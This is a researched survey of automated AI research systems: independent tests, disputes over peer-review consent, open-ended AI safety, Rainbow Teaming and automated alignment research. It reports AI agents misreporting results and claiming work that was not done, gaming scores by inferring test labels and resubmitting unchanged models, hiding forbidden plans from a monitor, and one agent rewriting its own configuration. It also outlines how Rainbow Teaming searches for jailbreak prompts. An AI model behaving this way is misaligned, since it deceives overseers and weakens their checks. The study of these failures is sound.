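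The choice of workshop also helped, because it welcomed negative results and the system could write a suitable paper about a method that failed. Sakana AI anticipated this criticism and replied that science suffers when researchers publish only their successes. That is a good reason for such workshops to exist, but the AI Scientist still passed review without having to find anything that worked.

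The result is still notable because, as far as the team knew, no system had previously written a complete paper that passed this kind of review. The models behind it are old by the standards of late 2026, so the test is weak evidence of what current systems could do.

### Other companies and the dispute over consent

Buntz later added a note to his article that another company, Autoscience, had made a similar claim on 3 March, before Sakana AI's announcement. Autoscience said that ICLR workshops had accepted several papers by its research agent, Carl.

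Sakana AI argued in a footnote that its result differed from another group's. The footnote doesn't name the group, but the description fits Autoscience. In that group's papers, people had written the related work section, polished the language and corrected the citations and formatting. The papers went to Tiny Papers, a track with lower requirements than most workshops. On average the reviewers recommended rejection, but the track accepted the papers because it aims to be inclusive. This supports Sakana AI's claim to have had the first fully AI-written paper to get passing scores, although Autoscience's papers were accepted and Sakana AI's was not.

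Later in March, a third company, Intology, announced workshop acceptances for papers by its system, Zochi. TechCrunch then reported that, according to ICLR, neither Intology nor Autoscience had told the conference about its AI-written papers beforehand. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, complained that companies were using peer reviewers to evaluate their systems for free and without their consent. Ashwinee Panda, an organiser of a different ICLR workshop, said the organisers there had refused Sakana AI's request to run its experiment at their workshop.

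The complaint is much stronger against companies that asked nobody for permission. Reviewers volunteer their time to help other researchers and to decide which work deserves an audience, and a company that hides its experiment takes that time for another purpose. Sakana AI asked the organisers, who could and sometimes did say no. But the reviewers' consent was fairly weak, because the opt-out system counted anyone who ignored the notice as willing, and those who stayed in could not know whether a paper they were reviewing was written by AI.

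The organisers could have obtained more explicit consent by asking for volunteers and assigning the AI-written papers only to them, without identifying those papers. Volunteers might have differed from ordinary reviewers, for example by being more enthusiastic about AI, so the test would have been a little less realistic.

### Rules and venues since 2025

Conferences had to decide how to treat papers that took much less human work than usual. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and made them responsible for what it produced. It also prohibited false or misleading claims and made-up data, whether or not a model was involved. The organisers restated these rules after complaints about poor AI-generated reviews and papers that seemed to be AI-generated. ICLR recommended that its workshops follow the same policy.

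Under these rules, a company could no longer submit AI-written papers without disclosing that AI wrote them. The requirement to take responsibility may matter more in the long run. If the AI Scientist's paper had been an ordinary submission in 2026, a person would have had to answer for its overlapping data and mistaken caption. Authors therefore have a reason to do the slow checking themselves instead of leaving it to reviewers.

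Disclosure rules are hard to enforce because an author who hides the use of a model may never be caught. Sakana AI watermarks its generated papers and recommends that others do the same, but this helps only when the people running a system want to be open about it. The company also raised an argument for delaying disclosure, that reviewers who know a paper is AI-written might not judge the science on its merits.

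*Nature* published the AI Scientist article in March 2026 and an editorial on the subject the same week. The Point, a Gambian newspaper, reprinted the editorial as *AI scientists are changing research- institutions!* (2026). In that version, the editors call the accepted paper's finding "unusually underwhelming". They say they published the *Nature* article because people need to know how such systems work and where they fail. During peer review, the researchers added more about the system's weaknesses and about ethics, and toned down their claims of full automation because people had helped to filter the results.

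The editors' main worry is volume. A system that keeps changing an analysis until something looks statistically significant could produce many papers with no real discoveries, and reviewers would have to read them. The AI Scientist's tree search could be used in this way. The editors also point out that people have long treated a finished paper as rough evidence of effort, for example when hiring, and that it no longer is if a paper costs a few dollars and takes no effort. It may also be hard to tell whose ideas a model has drawn on, so the original researchers might get no credit.

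An extract in Information for Practice's *AI scientists are changing research* (2026) describes *Nature*'s policy on language models. The journal requires authors to disclose their use of these models and doesn't accept a model as an author. When a model contributes to the creative part of a study, the journal encourages authors to submit the prompts and responses, much as they would submit data. For the workshop paper, such a record could have included the drafts the team rejected, which would have helped readers judge how much the selection mattered.

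Some researchers have instead set up separate venues. In October 2025 a Stanford-led group held Agents4Science, an online conference where AI systems had to be the main authors. AI systems also reviewed the submissions, and human experts assessed the best ones. A separate venue avoids the problem of consent because everyone taking part knows what they are reading. It also spares volunteers most of the extra reviewing, although AI reviewers can overlook the same kinds of error that human reviewers missed in the AI Scientist's paper.

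## 2025 to 2026: independent tests of automated research systems

The AI Scientist's developers reported many of its faults, but they also chose the experiments, the papers to examine and the workshop. From February 2025, researchers outside the project published their own tests. Some tried the whole system on a new task, while others looked for particular faults, such as uncredited borrowing or selective reporting.

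### The Siegen test of the 2024 system

Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested the template-based version of the AI Scientist in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025). Baumgart, a third-year computer science student at the University of Siegen in Germany, did all the setup, coding and running. He was a strong Python programmer with basic knowledge of machine learning.

The task was to make recommendation software use less energy. The team's template trained FunkSVD, a simple algorithm that predicts how people will rate films, on MovieLens-100k, a small standard dataset. The system used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o as its language model. The team supplied two sample ideas, and the system added ten.

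The system's literature check labelled all twelve ideas as new. One of the two samples, adjusting the learning rate during training, was long established, and the other was already published. The check also labelled the well-known technique of micro-batching (training on small groups of examples) as new. Beel and colleagues blame the check's reliance on keyword searches.

Five of the twelve experiments (42%) failed because the system couldn't fix its own coding errors, and some of the others ran but gave meaningless results. One sample idea was e-fold cross-validation, a proposed variant of cross-validation that saves energy by using fewer rounds. The ordinary method splits the data into k parts and trains k times, testing on a different part each time. The system planned to try the variant with 2, 3, 4 and 5 rounds but used 2 every time, and it never reran the ordinary method for comparison.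 Its results made the variant look more accurate, which Beel and colleagues consider impossible because the variant can only save energy.

According to the abstract, each round of editing made the code 8% longer on average, but in the detailed results only the first round did. For the seven experiments that ran, the five rounds added an average of 529, 118, 83, 66 and 21 characters to a template of 6,260. The final code was about 13% longer than the template, whereas five rounds of 8% growth would have made it 47% longer. Length is a crude measure, since changing one line can transform an experiment, but the figures fit the team's view that the system mostly reworked what it was given.

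The seven finished papers had a median of five references, and only 5 of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later. Four papers had structural faults such as missing figures or the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Four contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper presented a cut in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as evidence of energy efficiency, although memory use had risen.

The system's own reviewer rejected all seven papers but missed the most serious errors. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, although a conference had accepted five of the ten. (The study reports that the nine included four of the accepted papers, but also that the conference had rejected the tenth, which would put all five accepted papers among the nine.) The developers had likewise found that GPT-4o's own decisions rejected most accepted papers.

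### Costs, praise and limits

Language-model fees came to $42, or $6 per paper, and Beel and colleagues thought the developers' figure of about $15 was realistic for more complex work. The team spent 15 hours writing the template and about 10 on sample ideas, checking and refinement, or roughly 3.5 hours per paper. Including the 5 hours of installation raises this to 4.3. Without timing anyone, they estimated that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours for a similar paper and an experienced researcher 10 to 20.

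Their overall judgement was more favourable than the list of faults suggests. They compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but called the system a significant leap forward because it produced complete papers so cheaply and with so little help. They regarded its weaknesses as technical hurdles that later systems would probably overcome. They thought that, for now, such tools had little practical value and conferences shouldn't accept papers written entirely by AI.

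The test found these faults but can't establish how common they are, because all twelve ideas shared one task, one dataset, one model and one user. Even if the ideas were independent, five failures in twelve would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 15% to 72%. The team doesn't seem to have been unlucky, though, since it got papers from 58% of its ideas, compared with 29% for GPT-4o and 54% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the developers' own runs.

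### Borrowing without credit

To study how often such systems repackage existing work, Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents. Thirty-six were new proposals written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four were published proposals from an earlier study, and ten were papers that the AI Scientist's developers had showcased.

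The experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the suspected source papers to check every score of 4 or 5.

| Documents | Number | Confirmed score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| New proposals | 36 | 7 (19%) |
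| Published proposals | 4 | 2 (50%) |
| AI Scientist papers | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| All | 50 | 12 (24%) |

The total rises to 18 documents (36%) when it includes cases in which the source's authors couldn't be reached. One of the confirmed AI Scientist papers, "DualDiff", combines two networks using learned weights. The experts matched its main components to Switch Diffusion Transformer, a published design that the paper doesn't cite even though the system ran 20 rounds of reference searches.

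Automatic checks did badly even on an easier test. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write 480 disguised versions of real papers. A language model given both the disguised version and its source detected the copying about 89% of the time. Finding the source was the hard part, as the rate fell to 69% for GPT-4o and 51% for Claude when they had to search for it through Semantic Scholar. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 it was given.

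The experts were told to presume plagiarism, which may have raised their scores, and in four cases the source's authors lowered a score by at least two points. The study also had no comparison group of human proposals read with the same suspicion. It is good evidence of substantial uncredited overlap, but it doesn't show that AI borrows more than people do, or that the models were deliberately hiding their sources, a possibility the paper raises.

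### Benchmark choice, leakage and selective reporting

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested the template-free AI Scientist and another open-source system, Agent Laboratory. They invented a task so that the language models couldn't have seen it in training. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol", determines whether it should be accepted.

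To test how the systems choose benchmarks, Luo and colleagues gave each one 20 datasets of varying difficulty and asked it to pick four. The datasets' names didn't indicate their difficulty, but the prompt listed the best previous score on each. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, regardless of the order in which the datasets were listed. The AI Scientist named datasets in 350 of 1,000 research plans. In those plans, 47% of its choices came from the easiest fifth of the datasets, compared with 18% when the prompt left out the previous scores.

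To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the program had seen the test answers. They found no such leakage in 20 runs of each system. But the AI Scientist scored between 97% and 100% in four runs because it had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it made up. It made such replacements in five runs, and Agent Laboratory did so in two. The finished papers didn't always disclose the change.

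Luo and colleagues also gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the data so that results would look better on one of them. Neither system consistently reported the more favorable one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the prompt listed first, while the AI Scientist reported neither in 40% of its runs, using its own measures instead.

The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which experiment to pursue. Researchers normally compare versions of a program on validation data and save the test data for one final check, because choosing by test score favors versions that did well by chance. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, choosing sets that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, changed nothing else and had each system choose again, ten times per project.

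| System and choice | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist, worst on training and validation | 0% | 49.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Both systems were influenced by test scores they should not have used, the AI Scientist much more than the other. A reader of the finished paper would have little chance of noticing. When Luo and colleagues gave another language model only the papers and asked whether each contained a particular fault, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. When it also had the code and logs, it was right 74% of the time, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The team had planted some of the faults, so the rates may differ for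 faults that arise naturally.

Some developers now include this kind of check in their review process. *FARS* (2026) describes a system that produced 166 papers and a review process in which people compare each manuscript with its code, logs and raw output.

### General claims that the data contradict

A system can also get the right result from an experiment but explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, calls this "correct answer, wrong mechanism" and tests for it with a physics simulation. An agent had to work out whether the arrival times of light at a detector in ice could distinguish electrons from muons, which are similar but heavier particles. The fault appeared in 4 of 20 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, spread across four sets of instructions, and in 3 of 8 attempts by two Gemini 2.5 models.

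Three of the Claude cases involved the same mistake. The agent measured the share of light that arrived in the first 20% to 25% of each event's duration. At 10 metres the share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agent concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst. But electron events contained about eight times as much light, so a few late arrivals stretched their duration and lengthened the early window. In a fixed one-nanosecond window, the share was lower for electrons (0.17) than for muons (0.37). Even the original measure showed no difference at 25 metres.

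In the fourth Claude case, the instructions included a false claim about electrons. The agent checked the data and rejected the claim, but then defended its preferred measure with a claim that its own results contradicted. It said the geometry alone would spread muon arrival times over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its table showed a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds.

Eulig proposes turning an agent's explanation into a prediction and testing that prediction under conditions the agent didn't use to support the explanation. This test caught four of the seven cases. Catching the other three required recalculating the results with a measure already known to work, which wouldn't be available for a real discovery. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the cases, so catching all seven doesn't show how well the checks would work on new ones. The study covers one simulation, and Eulig alone classified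 the attempts. It shows that the fault exists in capable models, but not how common it is.

### Which faults have newer models reduced?

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15, with no time limit and up to five rounds to improve their work.

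All 135 attempts produced a submission, so failing to finish is no longer the main obstacle it was in the Siegen test. But only 21 passed the integrity check, and none met all the scientists' conditions. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers had each type of fault.

| Fault | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper doesn't match the code | 12 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
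| Numbers contradict the records | 14 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Claims of work that wasn't done | 11 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Test data used in development | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Literature or originality requirements unmet | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Inadequate analysis or explanation | 11 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Scientific targets missed | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The first three faults were much less common in each company's newer model than in its older one. Each pair ran in the same harness, so the improvement probably came from the models. This partly supports *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), which argues that progress will depend on better underlying models rather than more elaborate programs around them. But analysis improved only slightly, and GPT-6 Astra missed the scientific targets more often than its predecessor. Newer models have improved much more at accurately reporting what they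 did than at the science itself.

Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 attempts and found that agents had accepted their own checks too easily in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for example, wrote a program to confirm that it had run every experiment. The program reported that 41 of 41 experiments had run, but it took its list from the launch script, which had left out four of the planned runs.

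GPT-6 Astra also judged the submissions in this study, so it could have favoured its own papers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions again. It also rated OpenAI's agents the most reliable, so favouritism is unlikely to explain their lead. But it passed 12 submissions on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra passed 6, so the pass rates depend heavily on the judge.

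Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers in 18 of the papers. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or a single run presented as an average. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimated the share of such misplaced numbers at 81%. Many numbers that look invented may therefore be real results in the wrong place. Beel and colleagues didn't separate invented numbers from misplaced ones, so it isn't clear which kind they found.

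Better records may reduce unsupported statements in papers written by language models. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), models wrote papers from an overview of the research. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 9.8 unsupported statements per paper with a short overview and 2.3 with a longer one. The older Sonnet 4 made slightly fewer with the short overview (8.8) but far more with the longer one (5.8).

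Selective reporting persists in at least some newer systems. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 case study in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, though their records show that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluator corrected for it.

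There is less evidence about uncredited borrowing. The originality results in the table improve slightly with newer models, but they cover more than copying, and they don't come from experts searching for hidden sources, as in Gupta and Pruthi's study.

### Why checkable fields have advanced faster

In formal mathematics, a model can write a proof in a language that a computer checks step by step. The checker accepts the proof only if every step follows, regardless of how persuasive the accompanying explanation is. A model can therefore make thousands of attempts and have each one checked reliably without a human expert. People still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

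In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) counts formally verified deduction among the areas where AI is already superhuman. He thinks people are still better at understanding experiments in practice and recognising which questions are important. He also points out that proof settles mathematical claims, while empirical claims depend on experiment.

No program can give a similar verdict on an empirical paper. The paper's code may run without errors even though the training and test data overlap, as they did in the AI Scientist's workshop paper. A claim can also hold in every condition tested and fail in a new one, so Eulig's prediction test can show that an explanation is wrong but can't prove that it is right. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that the aims of an investigation change as it proceeds, so they are hard to reduce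 to one score. A system that pursues a fixed score may discard a strange result that a scientist would investigate.

Some machine learning research is nearly as easy to check as a proof, because a program can run each idea and measure the result. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a 2026 search that worked this way and soon beat a standard training method. The score showed which method did better on that test, but not why, or whether the gain would carry over to other tasks.

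Eulig's experiment shows the same divide within a single problem. All five Claude agents given the formula for a sound measure calculated it correctly and noticed where the data became too sparse to trust, but none of the five that had to find their own measure came up with one that worked at every distance. About half the tasks in *Into the Unknown* are similarly open-ended. For example, an agent asked how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate has no single score to improve and must first decide which experiment would answer the question.

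## 2020 to 2026: safety arguments about open-ended systems and their use in safety research

People value open-ended systems for their surprising results, but the same unpredictability makes these systems hard to constrain in advance. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman described this problem in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), four years before Clune helped create the AI Scientist. Designers can't list every harmful thing such a system might find, and tightly restricting the search also reduces what it can discover.

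### Creativity against control

In most machine learning, designers reward something close to what they want. If they want an accurate image classifier, they reward accuracy. Open-ended search is less direct, because its designers reward something like novelty or survival and hope that useful results will follow. Ecoffet and colleagues separate three things that can diverge:

- the ideal objective, which is what the designers want, including the absence of harm
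- the explicit incentives, which are what the algorithm rewards
- the agent incentives, which are what the resulting agents pursue if they can learn for themselves

Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution as an example, treating it as if it were a search for beneficial intelligence. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence. Humans have desires that once helped them reproduce, and with birth control they can now satisfy some of those desires without reproducing. Ecoffet and colleagues think this gap between what evolution selects for and what humans pursue is largely a good thing, because love, justice and much else that people value come from pursuing more than reproduction. Many safety methods try to close gaps of this kind, so they may conflict with open-ended approaches. But Ecoffet and colleagues judge the outcome by human values,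 and a designer who wanted only reproduction would see birth control as a loss of control.

To illustrate the trade-off, they imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that make weapons easier to build. In the other, a central agency controls research so tightly that progress suffers. Real attempts to steer open-ended processes have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc and didn't solve the intended problem.

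Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations and mostly propose experiments. In one, researchers would run a search for a while, copy it, and continue each copy with different random numbers. If the copies reached similar results, designers could at least roughly predict what the search would produce. Another would use a MAP-Elites grid with some cells marked as wanted and others as forbidden. The search would have to fill the wanted cells without ever finding a good solution for a forbidden one.

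### Later lists of risks

Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that many safety problems are also obstacles to making open-ended systems useful. If people can't understand what a system produces, they can't oversee it, and it stops being open-ended for them because they no longer learn from its output. Similarly, a system that nobody can direct might produce obscure theorems or useless proteins.

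They also warn of discoveries with harmful uses, agents that pursue the wrong goals, and changes that arrive faster than society can adapt. Their proposals include limits on risky exploration, systems designed to teach their human observers, and tools that alert people to unexpected results. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively while keeping it open-ended.

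Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) go further in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, titled *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* in an earlier version (2025). They name seven risks: unpredictability, weak control, misalignment, results that nobody can trace or reproduce, wasted resources, harm to society, and unavoidable trade-offs between speed, novelty and safety.

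Their central point is that a safety check can go out of date. Let R_t(A) be the harm that an observer at time t expects from artifact A, and let ε be the most harm the observer will accept. A check fails to cover the future if

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε but R_t(A_t\*) > ε, where t < t′ < t\*

The earlier artifact, A_t′, is acceptable, but the later one, A_t\*, is not. This failure is possible, but novelty alone doesn't make it likely, since a surprising result can be harmless. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit when they say that alignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. They also assert the three-way trade-off without proving it.

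The real examples vary in relevance. In one, an agent called OpenClaw deleted a user's emails after an instruction to ask first dropped out of its working memory, a failure that could also happen to an agent doing a routine task. A more relevant example is an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

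Sheth and colleagues propose checks that continue while the system runs. Monitors that need little compute would screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable ones. Designers could also keep exploration close to behaviour they know to be safe, or limit how much complexity can increase from one result to the next. These limits might give people time to understand the results, but they would restrict novelty, as Ecoffet and colleagues predicted.

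### A fixed budget and a narrow task

The AI Scientist is much more limited than the systems these arguments are mainly about. Even the template-free version works on one topic, within a fixed budget of experiments, and stops after writing a paper. Hughes and colleagues would call such a system finitely open-ended at most. They argue that novelty in a narrow field ends once the observer understands everything the system can offer, although people still make new discoveries in narrow fields by experimenting.

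The worry about long-term drift applies only weakly because the language models' weights don't change during a run and people can examine the results before starting another. It would apply more strongly if the system carried its archive from run to run or used its results to train its successor.

The problem of indirect incentives fully applies, because people want sound science but the program chooses experiments using a language model's judgement, which can favour a lucky test score. A budget also doesn't determine what the code does within it. The runtime incidents of 2024, for example, happened during small experiments with a time limit.

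A limit on each run also does not restrict the number of runs. If each run independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one such case would be about 1% over 100 runs and 63% over 10,000.

For a pipeline like this, though, the conflict between creativity and control is fairly mild. Restricting network access or enforcing the time limit outside the experiment code rules out few scientific ideas. Controlling which ideas the system can pursue would limit creativity more and is harder to do well.

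### Rainbow Teaming

Open-ended search can also help find and repair weaknesses in AI systems. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used it to find prompts that make chatbots give unsafe answers. Most of the paper's authors worked at Meta. Foerster was a co-author, and Andrei Lupu, one of three equal lead authors, was at both Meta and Oxford.

The method adapts MAP-Elites to a grid of ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack, with one test prompt in each of the 100 cells. The search repeats these steps:

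1. Pick a prompt from the archive and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell's risk and style. Discard the new version if it is too similar to the original.
3. Give the new prompt to the chatbot under test.
4. Have another language model, the judge, compare the answer with the one produced by the cell's current prompt. Keep whichever prompt led to the less safe answer.

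After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against Meta's Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Without the similarity check, the success rate against Llama 2 rose from 92% to 99%, but the archive filled up with near-copies. Samvelyan and colleagues accepted the lower success rate to find a wider range of weaknesses.

To make the Llama 2 model safer, the researchers ran the search 15 times, producing 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the archives and tested it on prompts from the other three.

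| Test of the Llama 2 model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success of prompts from the three unused archives | 92% | 0.3% |
| Success after running the search again on the trained model | 92% | 39% |
| School mathematics score (GSM8K) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| General knowledge score (MMLU) | 41.2% | 40.5% |

The 39% figure better indicates how the model would cope with a determined attacker, who can also look for new weaknesses after a repair. It is still a large improvement, and the model lost little general ability. Samvelyan and colleagues expected more rounds of searching and training to help further, but they didn't test this.

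The search can also exploit the judge by finding prompts that earn a good rating without exposing a real weakness. Samvelyan and colleagues had the judge compare pairs of answers partly because they thought a judge that gave numerical scores would be easier to exploit. In a separate test on cybersecurity, the automatic judges counted every prompt as a success against all four models, while human experts put the rate at 92% and 94% for the two smaller models and 80% for the two larger ones. The comparison doesn't show whether the difference arose because the search exploited the judges or because the judges were too strict.

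People chose the grid's risks and styles, so the search can't reveal a kind of risk that nobody thought to include. This makes the search easier to control, but less open-ended than the paper's title suggests. Sheth and colleagues agree that this use of open-ended search is an important benefit, but they argue that the risks of the search itself still need to be studied.

### Automated research on weak supervision

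In automated alignment research, AI agents do more of the work of studying how to get AI systems to act as people intend, including choosing a method and running the experiments. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported a test of this at Anthropic in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 studied how to train a strong model using labels from a much weaker one, as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

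The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The score, called performance gap recovered, is

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and the best accuracy were 80%, a student that scored 70% would have a PGR of 0.5.

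Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could invent new methods and check their scores as often as they liked. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the repeated checks in effect turned the test set into a validation set, so some of the agents' score could come from choosing lucky results.

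Tests on other data give a better idea of the methods' value. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system produced a gain of only 0.5 points, within the margin of error. Anthropic calls the method used in this trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may not have been tested on the production system.

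Agents that had to follow a fixed workflow did worse than those that could plan their own small preliminary experiments. Agents with no assigned starting point soon converged on similar ideas and made less progress. Giving each agent a vague suggestion of where to start worked best.

The same freedom let the agents game the measure. They did so in four ways, none of which the researchers had predicted:

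- They found shortcuts in the data, such as the fact that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right.
- They tried many random starting points, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- They changed one test prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in score.
- They ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they didn't need the weak teacher.

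Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting the number of score checks helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten checks over hundreds of hours. Keeping another dataset completely hidden until the end is a more useful safeguard because it doesn't restrict the methods agents can try.

### Repairing ten kinds of misbehaviour

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents a more practical task. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten problems in small language models, including deception, flattery and invented claims. Each problem had three to five tests that the agents could optimise for and another that they never saw.

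For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. A method that closed 90%, 80% and 10% of the gaps would score 42%, compared with an ordinary average of 60%. A method that made no progress on any one test would score 0 overall. This scoring discouraged agents from improving one test and neglecting the others.

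The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking. The top method for each problem also improved results on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to larger models. When agents optimised for only one test, the results didn't generalise.

The agents also beat ideas from 28 human safety researchers, taking 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea for each problem. But the humans had at most eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For three of the seven problems that people worked on, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for dividing the work so that people choose the tests, agents search for methods and people then refine those methods.

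The methods may not have fully preserved general ability. The study rejected a method only if the new model's 95% confidence interval on an ability test was entirely below the original model's, so a method that caused a smaller loss could still pass. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of the report, says only that the methods "largely" preserved ability.

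Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. It used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. But the agent was optimising for the same automated audit that produced the score, so the result doesn't show that the improved early version was almost as safe as the released model.

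A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported method. The monitor and the agents were all Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor might have missed the same things as the agents. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could be more difficult to catch.

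The search was fairly conventional. On the flattery problem, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique. Across the ten problems, a wider range of ideas wasn't associated with better results. Success here depended more on good tests than on open-ended exploration.

### Safety questions without a reliable test

Some of the most important alignment questions have no such tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two others, all at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that honest but mistaken AI systems doing alignment research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe.

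They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear standard of success. One fuzzy task is judging whether a model that passes an honesty test will stay honest in a new situation. If people reward AI researchers for work that looks right, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people are worst at spotting. In many fields, later experience reveals such mistakes, but in safety research the first clear sign could be a dangerous system already in use.

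Combining studies can create false confidence even when each study's uncertainty estimate is correct. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they all rely on a test with a 5% chance of being unable to detect the danger, that chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues think AI systems doing research would make such shared errors more common, because copies of a model have the same weights and training.

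Their argument is mainly theoretical and doesn't estimate how often this would happen. Chen and colleagues respond that their own task is safer to automate because tests chosen in advance determine the result. This answers the objection for the search itself, but people still have to decide whether better test scores mean a safer model. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training AI researchers on easier tasks and studying how well their skills transfer, or breaking difficult judgements into parts that people can check. They don't consider either approach ready.

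### Bengio's non-agentic "Scientist AI"

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that wouldn't act on its own. One part would develop theories to explain data, and the other would use them to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty instead of committing to one explanation. People could use the system in research, or to estimate the risk that another AI's planned action would cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high.

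Despite the similar name, this is very different from Sakana AI's AI Scientist, which is an agent. A system that only answers questions would have no reason to extend a time limit or tamper with a score unless its training gave it hidden goals.

One objection is that agents may be more useful. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems able to choose their own data and experiments would learn better, and that competition would favour them. Hughes and colleagues similarly think that open-ended discovery requires a system to keep adapting to the results of its own experiments. Anthropic's agents performed better when they planned their own work, which is modest evidence for this view.

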